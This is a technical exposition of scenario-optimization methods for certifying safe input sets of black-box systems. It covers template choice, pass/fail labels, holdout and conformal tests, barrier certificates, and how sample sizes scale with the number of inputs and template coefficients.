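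Without a good objective, the program could return w = 100, which lies above every score and certifies nothing. Ideally, the objective would maximize the volume of the certified set, but Wu and colleagues, working on controlled invariant sets, point out that this is intractable. Minimizing the average instead lowers the model, which tends to bring more of the region below zero. Xue and colleagues include an integral in the objective of their 2019 program for hybrid systems for the same purpose.

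For a polynomial on a box with uniform inputs, the average is a fixed weighted sum of the coefficients. In the example it is c₁ + c₃/3. If the integral is hard to compute, the tester can follow Wu and colleagues and add up the model's values at fixed, evenly spaced points that are separate from the random samples. The tester doesn't have to run the system at these points, since the objective involves only w. Averaging over the random samples would make the objective change with the data, but the theorem assumes a fixed objective.

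Simpson's rule solves the example. For any quadratic, the average over the interval from −1 to 1 is exactly

(2/3)·w(0) + (1/6)·w(−1) + (1/6)·w(1).

With many samples, the constraints force w(0) to be at least −0.25 and w(−1) and w(1) to be at least 0.75, so the average of w cannot fall below 1/12. The quadratic x² − 0.25 has this average and lies on or above the score everywhere, so it is the solution. It equals w + ξ from the two-sided fit and certifies the same set, |x| ≤ 0.5. The two programs need not agree, because the two-sided fit minimizes the largest error and this one minimizes the average height.

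The two-sided fit also identifies unsafe inputs. If w(c*, x) − ξ* > 0, then x is unsafe unless it violates a constraint. In the example, this condition is x² − 0.5 > 0, or |x| > 0.707. The fit therefore classifies inputs with |x| ≤ 0.5 as safe and those with |x| > 0.707 as unsafe, and leaves the inputs in between undecided. The outer limit coincides with the true boundary only because the lower line happens to touch the score where the score is zero. A single error level ε covers both classifications together, because the violation probability includes errors on either side.

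The margin also shows how well the template fits. Here it is 0.125, while the scores range from −0.25 to 0.75. But the lower side has a drawback besides the extra unknown. A run that scores far below its neighbors is especially safe, yet it can increase ξ and shrink the certified set everywhere. In the one-sided program, such a run has no effect.

### What a poor template costs

The same score gives very different certified sets under different templates. The table shows the two-sided fit with many samples.

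| Template | Margin ξ | Certified set | Share of safe inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁, or c₁ + c₂x | 0.5 | none | 0% |
| c₁ + c₂·\|x\| | 0.236 | \|x\| ≤ 0.25 | 35% |
| quadratic or cubic | 0.125 | \|x\| ≤ 0.5 | 71% |
| quartic | 0 | \|x\| ≤ 0.707 | 100% |

The best constant is 0.25, halfway between the lowest and highest scores. Adding the margin of 0.5 gives 0.75, which is above zero, so it certifies no inputs. Because the score is symmetric, adding a linear term to the constant or a cubic term to the quadratic does not help.

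The guarantee is equally valid in every row because it requires only that few unseen scores lie above w + ξ, not that the model be close to the score. A poor template therefore only reduces coverage. Each coefficient added to the template increases m, so a richer template requires more runs.

Xue and colleagues (2020) measured how much richer templates reduced the margin on simulated systems. For a biological model with nine state variables, raising the degree of the polynomial from 2 to 5 reduced the margin from 0.17 to 0.12. For a system with 101 state variables, raising the degree from 2 to 4 reduced it from 0.36 to 0.12. The choice of variables mattered more in a predator–prey model with delayed effects, where the margin was 24.84 for a template that used only time and 1.49 for one that also used the starting state. They recommend using engineering insight and physical knowledge to choose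 a template.

The margin of 1.49 came from a two-step fit. Xue and colleagues first estimated the coefficients from a small batch of data. They then held the coefficients fixed and solved the program on a larger batch, with ξ as the only unknown. Because m = 1, the required sample size no longer depends on the size of the template. The first step can use any fitting method, as long as the second batch is independent of the first.

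In principle, polynomials can recover almost the whole safe set. *Tractable approximations of sets defined with quantifiers* (Lasserre, 2014) proves this for bounded scores that are upper semicontinuous, which roughly means that a score takes the higher value where it jumps. A sequence of polynomials can stay above such a score everywhere while its average distance from the score shrinks to zero. If the score equals zero only on a set of zero volume, the volume of the safe set that these polynomials miss also shrinks to zero. Part of the proof resembles the use of ξ, in that Lasserre approximates a continuous function to within a small tolerance, then adds the tolerance to lift the polynomial above the function. Lasserre computes the polynomials from known formulas, whereas a black-box tester has to rely on samples.

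The tester can also gain coverage without raising the degree, by capping the score at a small positive value chosen in advance, for example by replacing s(x) with the smaller of s(x) and 0.01. The quadratic in the example does poorly because it has to rise to 0.75 at the ends of the interval, where the inputs are clearly unsafe. Capping removes that requirement and leaves the safe set unchanged, because every positive score stays positive. The one-sided program then tends to w(x) = 0.51x² − 0.25 and certifies |x| ≤ 0.70, almost all of the safe set, still using only three coefficients. In exchange, the tester gives up the buffer between the certified set and the true boundary.

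### Several specifications at once

A system often has to meet several specifications at once, such as limits on temperature and pressure. If s₁, …, s_q are their scores, the largest is at most zero exactly when the system meets every specification, so we can use it as a single score. The one-sided program then requires w(c, x_i) ≥ s_j(x_i) for every j. The constraints remain linear, and each run still counts as one random case, however many specifications there are.

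The alternative is to fit a separate model to each score and certify only the inputs that are safe under every model. Each score may be smoother than their maximum, which has kinks where the largest score switches from one specification to another. The tester also learns which specification rules out a given input. The same runs can be used to fit all the models, but the error levels add up, and so do the chances of an unlucky sample. With two specifications, a total ε of 0.01 split equally allows 0.005 for each.

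Suppose the example also requires x ≤ 0.3, with the score x − 0.3. A linear template fits this second score exactly, so separate models certify the inputs from −0.5 to 0.3. A single quadratic above both scores certifies nearly the same range, from −0.499 to 0.299, without splitting ε.

### Pass/fail outputs

Some systems report only whether a run passed or failed. For these systems, the tester can look for a polynomial p with the lowest average that satisfies p(x_i) ≥ 1 for every failed run and p(x_i) ≥ 0 for every passed run. The certified set is {x : p(x) < 1}. An unsafe input in this set would violate the first constraint, so the theorem bounds the probability of such inputs by ε, as before.

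*Simple Approximations of Semialgebraic Sets and their Applications to Control* (2015) uses this construction for sets with known polynomial formulas. It handles several specifications by requiring p ≥ 1 on the failure set of each. *Minimum volume semialgebraic sets for robust estimation* (2012) explains the objective. A non-negative polynomial that is at least 1 on a set is never below the set's indicator function, which is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. Its integral is therefore at least the volume of the set, and the smallest possible integral converges to that volume as the polynomial's degree rises.

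With bare labels, the quadratic template in the example approaches p(x) = 2x² as the number of samples grows, which certifies |x| < 0.707, the whole safe set. Bare labels certify more of the safe set than the full scores do because, as with capping, the quadratic no longer has to match the high scores at the ends. But the certified set now extends to the nearest failed run on each side, so it nearly always includes a thin unsafe strip. With 1,905 runs, the two strips together cover about 0.1 percent of the region on average, which is within the permitted 1 percent. The quadratic fitted to the full scores leaves a wide buffer instead.

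The example also makes pass/fail labels look better than they are, because its safe set is a single interval, and a quadratic can mark out any interval exactly. Complicated boundaries need higher degrees. *Convergence rates of moment-sum-of-squares hierarchies for volume approximation of semialgebraic sets* (2016) bounds the average excess of the best polynomial above an indicator function by a constant divided by the degree, so the tester has to double the degree to halve the bound.

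The two-sided program works poorly with pass/fail labels. If a pass scores −1 and a failure scores 1, a continuous model must be within ξ of both values at the boundary. With many samples, the margin ξ therefore cannot fall below about 1, whatever the template's degree, so it no longer measures how well the template fits.

### When the certified set is empty

An empty certified set can mean that the system has no safe inputs or that the template is too crude to find them. The lower bound of the two-sided fit, w − ξ, helps distinguish these cases. For the constant template, w − ξ is −0.25 and w + ξ is 0.75 at every input. Zero lies between these bounds, so the fit doesn't show whether any input is safe, and a better template might succeed. If w − ξ were above zero throughout the region, at most a share ε of the inputs could be safe, and no template would help much.

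Similarly, an input outside a nonempty set may still be safe. In their work on hybrid systems, Xue and colleagues note that a starting state that fails their test may not lead to an unsafe state, because the test is sufficient for safety but not necessary. When they tried to verify a pendulum for all its starting states and the constraints had no solution, they concluded only that they had "no knowledge of the safety of this system".

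Wu and colleagues, working on controlled invariant sets, prevent empty results by requiring the set to contain a chosen point x₀, preferably far from the edge of the region. In the notation used here, the tester adds the constraint w(c, x₀) ≤ −0.1, relaxes the sampled constraints to w(c, x_i) ≥ s(x_i) − λ, and minimizes λ ≥ 0. The result counts as a certificate only if λ = 0. In that case, a second linear program chooses among the solutions by lowering the model's values at the fixed, evenly spaced points. With x₀ = 0, the quadratic template reaches λ = 0, and the second program again gives x² − 0.25. The constant template needs λ = 0.85, so the tester gets an explicit failure instead of an empty set.

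A crude template can also work if the input region is smaller. On the interval from −0.6 to 0.6, the highest score in the example is −0.12, so even a constant template certifies the whole interval, provided the tester draws fresh runs from that interval.

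## What the guarantee says about inputs inside the certified set

The scenario theorem measures errors as a fraction of the whole input region, but an operator wants to know what fraction of the certified set is unsafe. If the set is small, that fraction can be much larger than ε.

### The exact statement

Let A be the certified set. As explained above, every unsafe input in A breaks one of the program's constraints, so

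P( x ∈ A and s(x) > 0 ) ≤ V(z_N) ≤ ε,

where the last inequality holds with confidence at least 1 − β. If a tester drew a million fresh starting points from the tank's whole rectangle, then at ε = 0.01 about 10,000 of them at most would be both certified and unsafe.

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, derive a bound of the same form for a racing drone that must overtake an opponent before a gate. They compute a lower bound on a value that is positive when the drone can succeed safely, and certify the states where this lower bound is at least zero. A state is wrongly certified only if its lower bound is too high, so wrong certifications are at most as frequent as wrong lower bounds. With 158 sampled pairs of neighboring starting states and β = 0.001, they allow at most 10 percent of cases to be both certified and unsafe. Their proof bounds the drone's deviation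 at each time step separately, so a guarantee for all steps together would need more samples or a larger ε.

### Errors as a share of the certified set

An operator who starts the tank only from certified points never uses the rest of the rectangle. The failure rate of those starts is the conditional probability

P( s(x) > 0 | x ∈ A ) = P( x ∈ A and s(x) > 0 ) / P(A) ≤ ε / P(A).

With ε = 0.01, a certified set that holds half the region may be up to 2 percent unsafe, and one that holds a tenth may be up to 10 percent unsafe. If the set holds 1 percent of the region or less, the bound is useless. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the errors are spread evenly over the region, so A may contain all of them or none. In the x⁴ example, the bound is 2 percent, but the set contains no unsafe inputs.

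Suppose a software fault makes the tank overheat from any start in a strip that covers 0.1 percent of the rectangle, and the starts around the strip are safe. A sample of 2,126 runs has about a 12 percent chance of containing no point from the strip, and the fitted model may then certify the whole strip. If it does, and the certified set covers a tenth of the rectangle, one in a hundred certified starts overheats the tank.

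The tester can find P(A) without running the system, because membership in A depends only on the fitted formula. A computer can evaluate the formula at a million random points in seconds. Dividing by P(A) doesn't reduce the confidence, since the conditional bound holds whenever the joint bound does.

The tester can bring the conditional bound down to 1 percent by choosing a smaller ε before sampling. This takes many more runs if A turns out to be small. The table uses the tank's four unknowns and β = 10⁻⁶.

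| Share of the region in A | Largest unsafe share of A at ε = 0.01 | Runs needed to bring it to 1% by lowering ε |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1% | 2,126 |
| half | 2% | 4,261 |
| a tenth | 10% | 21,342 |

### What the bound leaves out

Xue and colleagues describe their 2019 under-approximation as statistically sound, which is weaker than lying entirely inside the safe set.

The guarantee also doesn't establish whether any particular input is safe. A start at 40 °C with a heat load of 5 kilowatts is either safe or unsafe, and the 1 percent describes the region as a whole. If that start lies in the faulty strip, an operator who uses it every day gains nothing from the low error rate. The operator can check such an important input by running the system on it, and one run is enough if the system is deterministic.

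Nor does the guarantee promise a large set, since even the empty set meets the definition.

### Testing inputs inside the set

The direct way to bound the unsafe share of A is to test fresh inputs drawn from A. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) does this by rejection sampling. For the tank, the tester draws points from the whole rectangle, discards those outside A, and runs the system only on the rest. If A fills a tenth of the rectangle, each test run takes about ten draws, but the nine discarded points add almost no work.

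If 1,375 test runs in A produce no failures, the unsafe share of A is bounded at 1 percent for β = 10⁻⁶, just as in a pass-rate test of the whole region. For the tank, fitting the model takes 2,126 runs, so fitting and testing together take 3,501, compared with 21,342 in the last row of the table.

Statisticians call this a holdout test, because the test data play no part in the fit. Once A is fixed, each test run fails independently with the same unknown probability, however the tester arrived at A. The number of unknowns, the convexity of the constraints and the quality of the optimum no longer matter. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* that the test therefore also works for sets produced by neural networks. A tester may even redraw the boundary of A by hand, as long as this happens before the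 test.

The test requires 1,375 runs that do nothing to improve the model. At an hour each, they would occupy the tank for eight weeks. Because the test allows no failures, it can also reject a good set. If 0.1 percent of A is unsafe, a tenth of the permitted share, the chance that all 1,375 runs pass is only about one in four.

### When some test runs fail

One failure doesn't invalidate the set. With k failures in M runs, the upper bound on the unsafe share is the largest e for which

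Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(M, j) e^j (1 − e)^(M−j) ≥ β.

This is the highest failure rate at which so few failures would still have probability at least β.

| Failures | Bound after 1,375 runs | Runs needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1,375 |
| 1 | 1.21% | 1,661 |
| 2 | 1.38% | 1,905 |
| 3 | 1.54% | 2,126 |

The last column repeats the sample sizes for scenario programs with one, two, three and four unknowns. The formulas are the same, with k + 1 in place of m, so allowing one more failure in a test requires as many extra runs as adding one unknown to a fit. A test of 2,126 runs that allows three failures would pass the set with 0.1 percent unsafe inputs about 83 percent of the time. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance, because continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the bound.

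Accepting some failures can make the certified set larger. Lin and Bansal studied three simulated cars that must avoid colliding, a system with nine state variables, and used a neural network to estimate which states are safe. By lowering the guaranteed safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 percent, they increased the certified volume by about 45 percent. Choosing the best of many candidate sets after testing them requires a correction, because each candidate's bound has a chance of up to β of being wrong. They set β to 10⁻¹⁶, so even with a million candidates, the total chance of a wrong bound would be at most 10⁻¹⁰.

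The tester can instead shrink the set by replacing the rule w + ξ ≤ 0 with w + ξ < −τ, where τ is just large enough to exclude every failed run. Choosing τ is a scenario program with one unknown, so the same 1,375 runs are enough to show that at most 1 percent of the original set is both unsafe and still certified. If the smaller set has half the probability of the original, up to 2 percent of it may be unsafe.

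To extend their certified region during flight, Smith and colleagues draw a ball around a point on its boundary and simulate 158 random starts from the ball. If any start fails, they reduce the radius to exclude the nearest failure and try again with a fresh batch. They regard the last batch as the verification and leave a guarantee for the whole loop to future work. A simple guarantee is that, with at most R rounds, the chance that any bad ball passes is at most Rβ. Their batches are larger than this test needs, since 66 runs without a failure already give ε = 0.1 at β = 0.001. The extra simulations matter because the controller has to act every tenth of a second.

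### When the scenario bound is preferable

Dietrich and colleagues (2025) compared holdout tests with scenario bounds on forward reachable sets, which are meant to contain every state a system can reach at a given time. A violation here is a trajectory that ends outside the set. They used 3,000 simulated trajectories per system and β = 10⁻⁹.

For a chaotic oscillator, fitting on half the data and testing on the other half gave ε = 0.018 in about 10 to 15 seconds. The wait-and-judge bound from all 3,000 trajectories was 0.035 and took 22 minutes, because it required re-solving the program after removing each trajectory in turn. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the best split gave 0.019 in under a minute, while the wait-and-judge bound was 0.051 and took five and a half hours. Lopsided splits gave much looser bounds for the oscillator, 0.776 with ten trajectories for fitting and 0.874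 with ten for testing.

Their programs were not convex, which is the hardest case for scenario bounds. A linear program like the tank's gets a tighter bound. With 3,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁹, the binomial tail bounds the joint error at 0.97 percent. If the tester instead fits on 1,500 runs and then sees no failures in 1,500 test runs inside A, the bound on the unsafe share of A is 1.37 percent. The scenario bound on that share is 0.97 percent divided by P(A), which is below 1.37 percent when A holds more than about 71 percent of the region.

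A test without failures is also far from certain. With four unknowns and 1,500 runs, the average error can be as high as 4/1,501, or 0.27 percent of the region. If all of that error lay in a certified set covering most of the region, the tester should expect about four failures, which would raise the holdout bound to 2.1 percent. The scenario bound is therefore the better choice when runs are limited and the certified set is large.

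It also suits recorded data, where the tester cannot run new tests inside A. Held-out records help only if they fall in A, so if A holds a tenth of the region, the tester would need about 13,750 of them to get 1,375 tests.

Scenario theory can now be used to answer, without new data, some questions that arise after the fit. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, designed an aircraft controller from 2,000 sampled sets of aerodynamic parameters. The solution depended on four of those samples. At β = 10⁻⁷, this bounds the probability of violating the design constraint at 1.53 percent. When that constraint holds, the controller's cost is at most 12.04.

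The wait-and-judge formula can also bound how often the cost would exceed 80 percent of that limit. In 71 of the 2,000 samples, the controller failed a stricter constraint that, when met, guarantees the lower cost. Adding these to the four support samples gives a complexity of at most 75, for which the formula gives a bound of 6.94 percent. A holdout test with 2,000 fresh samples and the same 71 failures would give a slightly tighter bound of about 6.2 percent, but would require twice the data.

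The tester could use the same method to find how often certified starts bring the tank above 75 °C. They would count the certified runs that did so, add the support samples to that count and apply the formula. The method works for procedures whose solution doesn't depend on the order of the samples, stays the same when new samples satisfy its constraints, and changes when a new sample violates them. A linear program with a fixed rule for breaking ties meets these conditions.

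### The link to conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts error bounds on any predictor. Its split version starts from a fixed model w and K fresh runs. The tester computes the gap s(x_i) − w(x_i) for each run and takes the l-th largest gap as the margin q. A new gap is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 gaps, so a new score exceeds w + q with probability at most l/(K + 1). The certified set consists of the inputs where w + q ≤ 0.

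This probability is an average over possible calibration samples. With K = 999 and l = 10, the average error is 1 percent, but about 46 percent of calibration samples give a larger error. The tester can get a PAC guarantee by using the binomial tail again, with l in place of m. Using the largest gap as the margin (l = 1) takes 1,375 runs for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. This choice of margin gives the two-step fit described earlier, in which ξ is the only unknown in the second program. If the runs come from the whole region, the result is again a joint bound, and the unsafe share of A can be as high as ε/P(A).

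O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) formally established the connection in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*. They treat the ranking of the gaps as a scenario program with one unknown and some discarded constraints, and conversely recover known scenario bounds from conformal prediction. A follow-up, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026), extends the conformal reading to general procedures that discard samples, and describes its value as mainly interpretive.

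The methods differ in what the tester must decide in advance. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) stress that a conformal error rate must not depend on the number of failures observed, and that it does in Lin and Bansal's conformal derivation. Lin and Bansal's final formula is still valid, because it is the holdout bound. Making the conformal guarantee hold for every possible number of failures at once weakens it. In 50 trials on the oscillator, the average bound from 1,500 test samples was 2.80 percent for conformal prediction and 2.26 percent for the holdout test. With 15,000 samples, the averages were 0.84 and 0.73 percent.

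Dietrich and colleagues (2026) also compared conformal prediction with a one-unknown scenario program that adjusts the size of a fixed ellipse. The ellipse started with a volume of about 19.5. With 1,047 samples and a nominal error of 5 percent, the conformal procedure reduced the volume by 3.2 and the scenario program reduced it by only 0.2. But the conformal error rate was an average, and at β = 10⁻⁹ the sample guaranteed only an error below about 10 percent. They conclude that conformal prediction needs more data for a PAC guarantee. The extra data are needed to keep the coverage close to a nominal average. A tester who accepts a more cautious margin can choose a smaller l and needs no more runs than the scenario program does.

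### When only the coverage is uncertain

A different kind of guarantee is possible when the system's equations are known. In their 2019 work on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes, Xue and colleagues look for a barrier certificate, a function B of the state with four properties:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- Along every motion, the rate of change of B is at most −λB, for a chosen constant λ.
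- At every switch, the new value of B is at most σ times the old one, with σ ≥ 0.
- B is at most zero at every initial state.

If B starts at or below zero, the second condition keeps e^(λt)B from rising, so B stays at or below zero between switches. The third condition keeps it there at each switch. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

Xue and colleagues enforce the first three conditions everywhere. They divide the state space into boxes and use interval arithmetic to replace each condition on a box with a linear inequality that implies it, so every initial state with B ≤ 0 is safe. They use random samples only for the condition on initial states, to estimate how many of them satisfy B ≤ 0.

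With the black-box method, the tester can measure the certified set as precisely as needed, but some inputs in it may be unsafe. A PAC barrier certificate guarantees soundness but leaves coverage uncertain. An operator who checks that B ≤ 0 before each start is safe even after an unlucky sample, but fewer starts will pass the check than expected.

One of their examples is a pendulum with uncertain physical parameters. They had failed to find a barrier that covered all the initial states, but with sampling they found a barrier B that was positive at 180 of 10,000 sampled initial states. They report that at most 2.1 percent of initial states are uncovered, at β = 10⁻¹². Their formula gives 3.1 percent, and the reported figure matches the formula without its square-root term. They also apply the theorem for a single unknown, although they had fitted the coefficients of B to the same samples.

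Both problems are easy to fix because evaluating B at fresh initial states requires no simulation. If 180 of 10,000 fresh states again had positive values, the holdout bound would be 2.9 percent. Neither problem affects the safety of the states where B ≤ 0.

Coverage can improve without more samples. For a system of two connected water tanks, Xue and colleagues first treated the unsafe region as a single box, and 3,559 of 10,000 sampled states fell outside the safe set. Dividing the region into 25 boxes made the inequalities less conservative and reduced that number to nine, and using 100 boxes reduced it to zero. They then used an automated solver to confirm that the last barrier meets all four conditions exactly, which proves the system safe from every initial state.

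## How the program grows with state, input and template size

The tank has two inputs and its model has four unknowns, but many systems have far more variables. Xue and colleagues claimed in 2019 that the size of the linear program does not depend on the dimension of the state space. This is true of variables that stay hidden inside the system, but it is true of input variables only if the tester keeps the template small.

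### Rows and columns

A linear program can be written as a table with one row per inequality and one column per unknown. In the two-sided program, the unknowns are the coefficients and the margin. Each run adds two rows, and the limits on each unknown add two more.

Hidden variables don't appear in these rows, because each run contributes only its input and its score. They also don't affect the number of runs, since the simple sample-size rule uses only ε, β and m. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, an affine template (a constant plus a multiple of each input) for the tank needs 5,406 runs whether the controller tracks ten internal variables or 10,000.

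A complicated controller may produce a score that an affine template fits poorly, but the program grows only if the tester switches to a richer template.

### Counting coefficients

A full polynomial of degree d in n inputs has C(n+d, d) coefficients, one for each product of powers whose exponents add up to at most d. With two inputs and degree 2, the six terms are 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². For a fixed degree and many inputs, the count grows roughly as n^d/d!.

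Each coefficient adds a column to the program and, under the simple rule, 2/ε runs, or 200 at ε = 0.01. The table uses β = 10⁻¹⁰ and includes the margin in m.

| Inputs n | Template | Coefficients | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | affine | 3 | 5,406 |
| 2 | quadratic | 6 | 6,006 |
| 2 | quartic | 15 | 7,806 |
| 9 | affine | 10 | 6,806 |
| 9 | quadratic | 55 | 15,806 |
| 9 | quartic | 715 | 147,806 |
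| 101 | affine | 102 | 25,206 |
| 101 | quadratic | 5,253 | 1,055,406 |
| 101 | quartic | 4,780,230 | 956,050,806 |

At one minute per run, the affine template in 101 inputs takes two and a half weeks of testing, and the quadratic template takes two years. Using the exact binomial tail reduces the sample sizes to roughly 18,000 and 570,000, but the quadratic template still needs too many runs for most physical systems.

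Memory also becomes a problem, because the number of rows grows with the number of columns, so the table's size grows roughly as the square of m. Stored in full at eight bytes per entry, the table for 101 inputs takes about 42 megabytes in the affine program and about 89 gigabytes in the quadratic one.

Even an affine template can be too large. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) considers a network that reads handwritten digits from 784-pixel images. The analysis needed nine affine functions, one for each wrong digit, with 7,065 coefficients in total. The program had more than 630,000 constraints and ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes, even with the error level set as high as 40 percent.

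The same growth occurs in methods that work from known equations. One method in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) adds one state variable to each of two robot models. This raises the number of terms in a degree-4 barrier from 126 to 210 for the model with five variables, and from 210 to 330 for the model with six.

The non-negative template that Wu and colleagues use for one-step safety grows faster still. It has (κ+1)^n coefficients, where κ is the highest power allowed for each variable. Even κ = 1 gives 4,096 coefficients for 12 variables and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 101.

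### When the input is the starting state

An engineer who wants to know which starting states are safe has to treat every state variable as an input, so n is the state dimension and the table above applies in full.

Wu and colleagues, working on controlled invariant sets, repeat the claim that the method's complexity is independent of the state dimension. Their main example is a 12-dimensional Lorenz model, for which they used 27,611 samples at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻²⁰. They used the same number for an oscillator with two state variables. The sample counts are equal because both templates have 91 coefficients. The Lorenz template was quadratic and the oscillator template had degree 12, and C(14, 2) = C(14, 12) = 91. A full polynomial of degree 12 in 12 variables has 2,704,156 coefficients and would need about 541 million samples.

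For the Lorenz model, the quadratic template gave a set that filled 79 percent of the region, and the computation took 11.9 seconds. The example shows that a small template can work well in 12 dimensions, but not that the dimension is irrelevant. A tester can limit the sample size in any dimension by lowering the template's degree, but may then certify less of the safe set.

### Experiments with 9 and 101 state variables

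In 2020, Xue and colleagues tested how their method scales on the biological model with nine state variables and the 101-variable system mentioned earlier. For each system, they drew random starting states and random times, ran the system from each starting state, and recorded one state variable at every sampled time. They then fitted a single polynomial to all the readings.

The error level for the sampled starts was 0.3 in the nine-variable model and 0.2 in the larger system, and the error level for the sampled times was 0.2 in both. The combined guarantee over starts and times is flawed because its proof reuses the time samples. To check the results, the researchers simulated 10,000 new starts and counted how many stayed within the margin of the fitted curve.

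| State variables | Degree | Starts × times | Margin | Solving time | Fresh starts within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 181 × 271 | 0.17 | 167 s | over 97.87% |
| 9 | 5 | 201 × 301 | 0.12 | 224 s | over 98.56% |
| 101 | 2 | 271 × 271 | 0.36 | 398 s | 98.07% |
| 101 | 4 | 291 × 291 | 0.12 | 398 s | 100% |

For the nine-variable model, a start counted as a success if it stayed within the margin at least 95 percent of the time, while for the larger system it had to do so at every time checked. All four shares of successes are far above the 70 or 80 percent that the error levels for the starts require. Xue and colleagues write that higher degrees took longer, but the two solving times for the larger system are the same to a hundredth of a second, so one is probably a copying error.

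All four models were polynomials in time alone. A quadratic in time has three coefficients whether the system has nine state variables or 101, so the sample size did not depend on the number of state variables. If the quadratic for the larger system had also included the starting state, it would have had 5,356 coefficients. At the same error levels, the program would have needed 53,801 starting states and 53,801 times, or 2.9 billion readings instead of 73,441.

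A model that ignores the starting state gives the same band of outputs for every start. If the band avoids the unsafe values, as it did in these examples, the model can certify the whole region. Otherwise it can certify none of it, because it cannot separate the safe starts from the unsafe ones. The constant template in the earlier example had the same limitation. The experiments therefore test how well the method bounds the behavior of a large system, but not how well it finds safe inputs in many dimensions.

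The examples were also favorable to models of this kind. Each starting variable ranged over an interval only 0.1 wide, so the runs began close together. In the larger system, the recorded variable's rate of change depends on an average of dozens of the other variables, so many of the differences between starts should cancel out. A wider region, or an output that depends strongly on a few starting values, would need a much larger margin.

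The sample sizes are small partly because the error levels are high. With error levels of 0.01 for both starts and times, the quadratic in time would need 5,406 starts and 5,406 times, or about 29 million readings.

### Fixing the coefficients with a pilot sample

The predator–prey model with delayed effects has only two state variables, but when Xue and colleagues included the starting state, the solver had no result after two hours. They used a polynomial of degree 4 in the two starting values and time, which has 35 coefficients. At error levels of 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, this required 1,181 starting states and 1,181 times, or about 1.4 million readings in total.

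Their shortcut is the two-step fit described earlier. The first program, on a pilot sample of 50 starts and 50 times, took under two seconds. The second, which solves only for the margin, needed 481 starts and 481 times.

| Model | Method | Starts and times, each | Margin | Time for the main program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| time and starting state | full program | 1,181 | none found | over 2 hours |
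| time and starting state | pilot, then margin | 481 | 1.49 | 269 s |
| time only | full program | 581 | 24.84 | 6,635 s |
| time only | pilot, then margin | 481 | 25.96 | 71 s |

The shortcut was about 90 times faster for the model in time alone and widened the margin by less than 5 percent. For the model that includes the starting state, the shortcut gave a margin of 1.49, and without it there was no answer. The second result matters more for finding safe inputs, because only that model can distinguish between starting states.

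The second program doesn't need a solver, because once the coefficients are fixed, the smallest margin that satisfies every constraint is the largest gap between the model and a reading. A computer can find the largest of 231,361 gaps in a fraction of a second.

In *FAST*, Carè, Garatti and Campi (2014) developed the general theory of this shortcut. Their method solves a full program on N₁ samples, draws N₂ fresh ones, and raises the margin just enough to cover both batches. The probability that the violation exceeds ε is at most (1 − ε)^N₂ times the binomial tail for the first program. The first program usually has too few samples for its tail to lower this bound much, so the tester needs about ln(1/β)/ε fresh samples, however many coefficients there are. Based on experience, they recommend setting N₁ to 20 samples per coefficient.

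The two-step method was tested on a production plan for five machines and ten products, which has 50 unknowns besides the cost. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁹, the ordinary scenario program needed 10,580 samples and took 7,760 seconds. The two-step method used 1,000 samples and then 2,062 more, and took 95 seconds. Its guaranteed profit was about 1 percent lower.

For the full quadratic in 101 inputs, the same procedure takes 105,060 pilot runs and 2,292 fresh ones, about a tenth of the 1,055,406 that the simple rule requires. The pilot batch still grows with the template, but the number of coefficients no longer multiplies 1/ε. Reducing ε therefore adds runs only to the second batch, where each run takes little computation to process.

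A pilot that is too small gives a wide final margin, but the tester can bound the loss. The full program, which fits all the coefficients to both batches together, could not give a margin below the pilot's because it must satisfy all the pilot's constraints and more. If the pilot's margin is 1.2 and the final one is 1.5, the full program could have lowered the final margin by at most 0.3.

### Why the second batch must be fresh

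As in the holdout test, the fit must not use any inputs from the second batch. The pilot's inputs cannot be reused for this batch, because the first program set the coefficients to make the gaps at those inputs small. In an extreme case, a polynomial in one variable with 481 coefficients can pass exactly through 481 readings. The largest gap is then zero, and the formula for one unknown would still give an error of at most 10 percent, even though the model could be wrong at almost every other input. Dietrich and colleagues warn that scarce data can lead testers to contaminate a test set in this way.

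Xue and colleagues do not say whether their 481 starts included the 50 from the pilot. An overlap would have done little harm, because with a single unknown, an error level of 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the exact condition requires only 219 fresh starts, and at least 431 would have been fresh. Including the pilot's readings in the search for the largest gap is also harmless, since they can only widen the margin, but it is a mistake to count them toward the required number of starts.

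### Smaller templates

A tester can also reduce the number of coefficients by leaving out terms. A quadratic in 101 inputs has 203 coefficients instead of 5,253 if it leaves out products of different inputs, and this smaller model needs 45,406 runs. But it cannot represent interactions between inputs. For example, if extra heat raises the tank's peak temperature more when the tank starts hot, the model needs the product of those two inputs.

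Features chosen from knowledge of the system can shrink the program even more. In the 101-variable system, the tester might use only the starting value of the recorded variable and the average of the others. A quadratic in these two features has six coefficients and needs 6,006 runs.

The tester can also use a separate pilot to choose the terms. Li and colleagues do this for images, refitting only the coefficients that were largest in the pilot.

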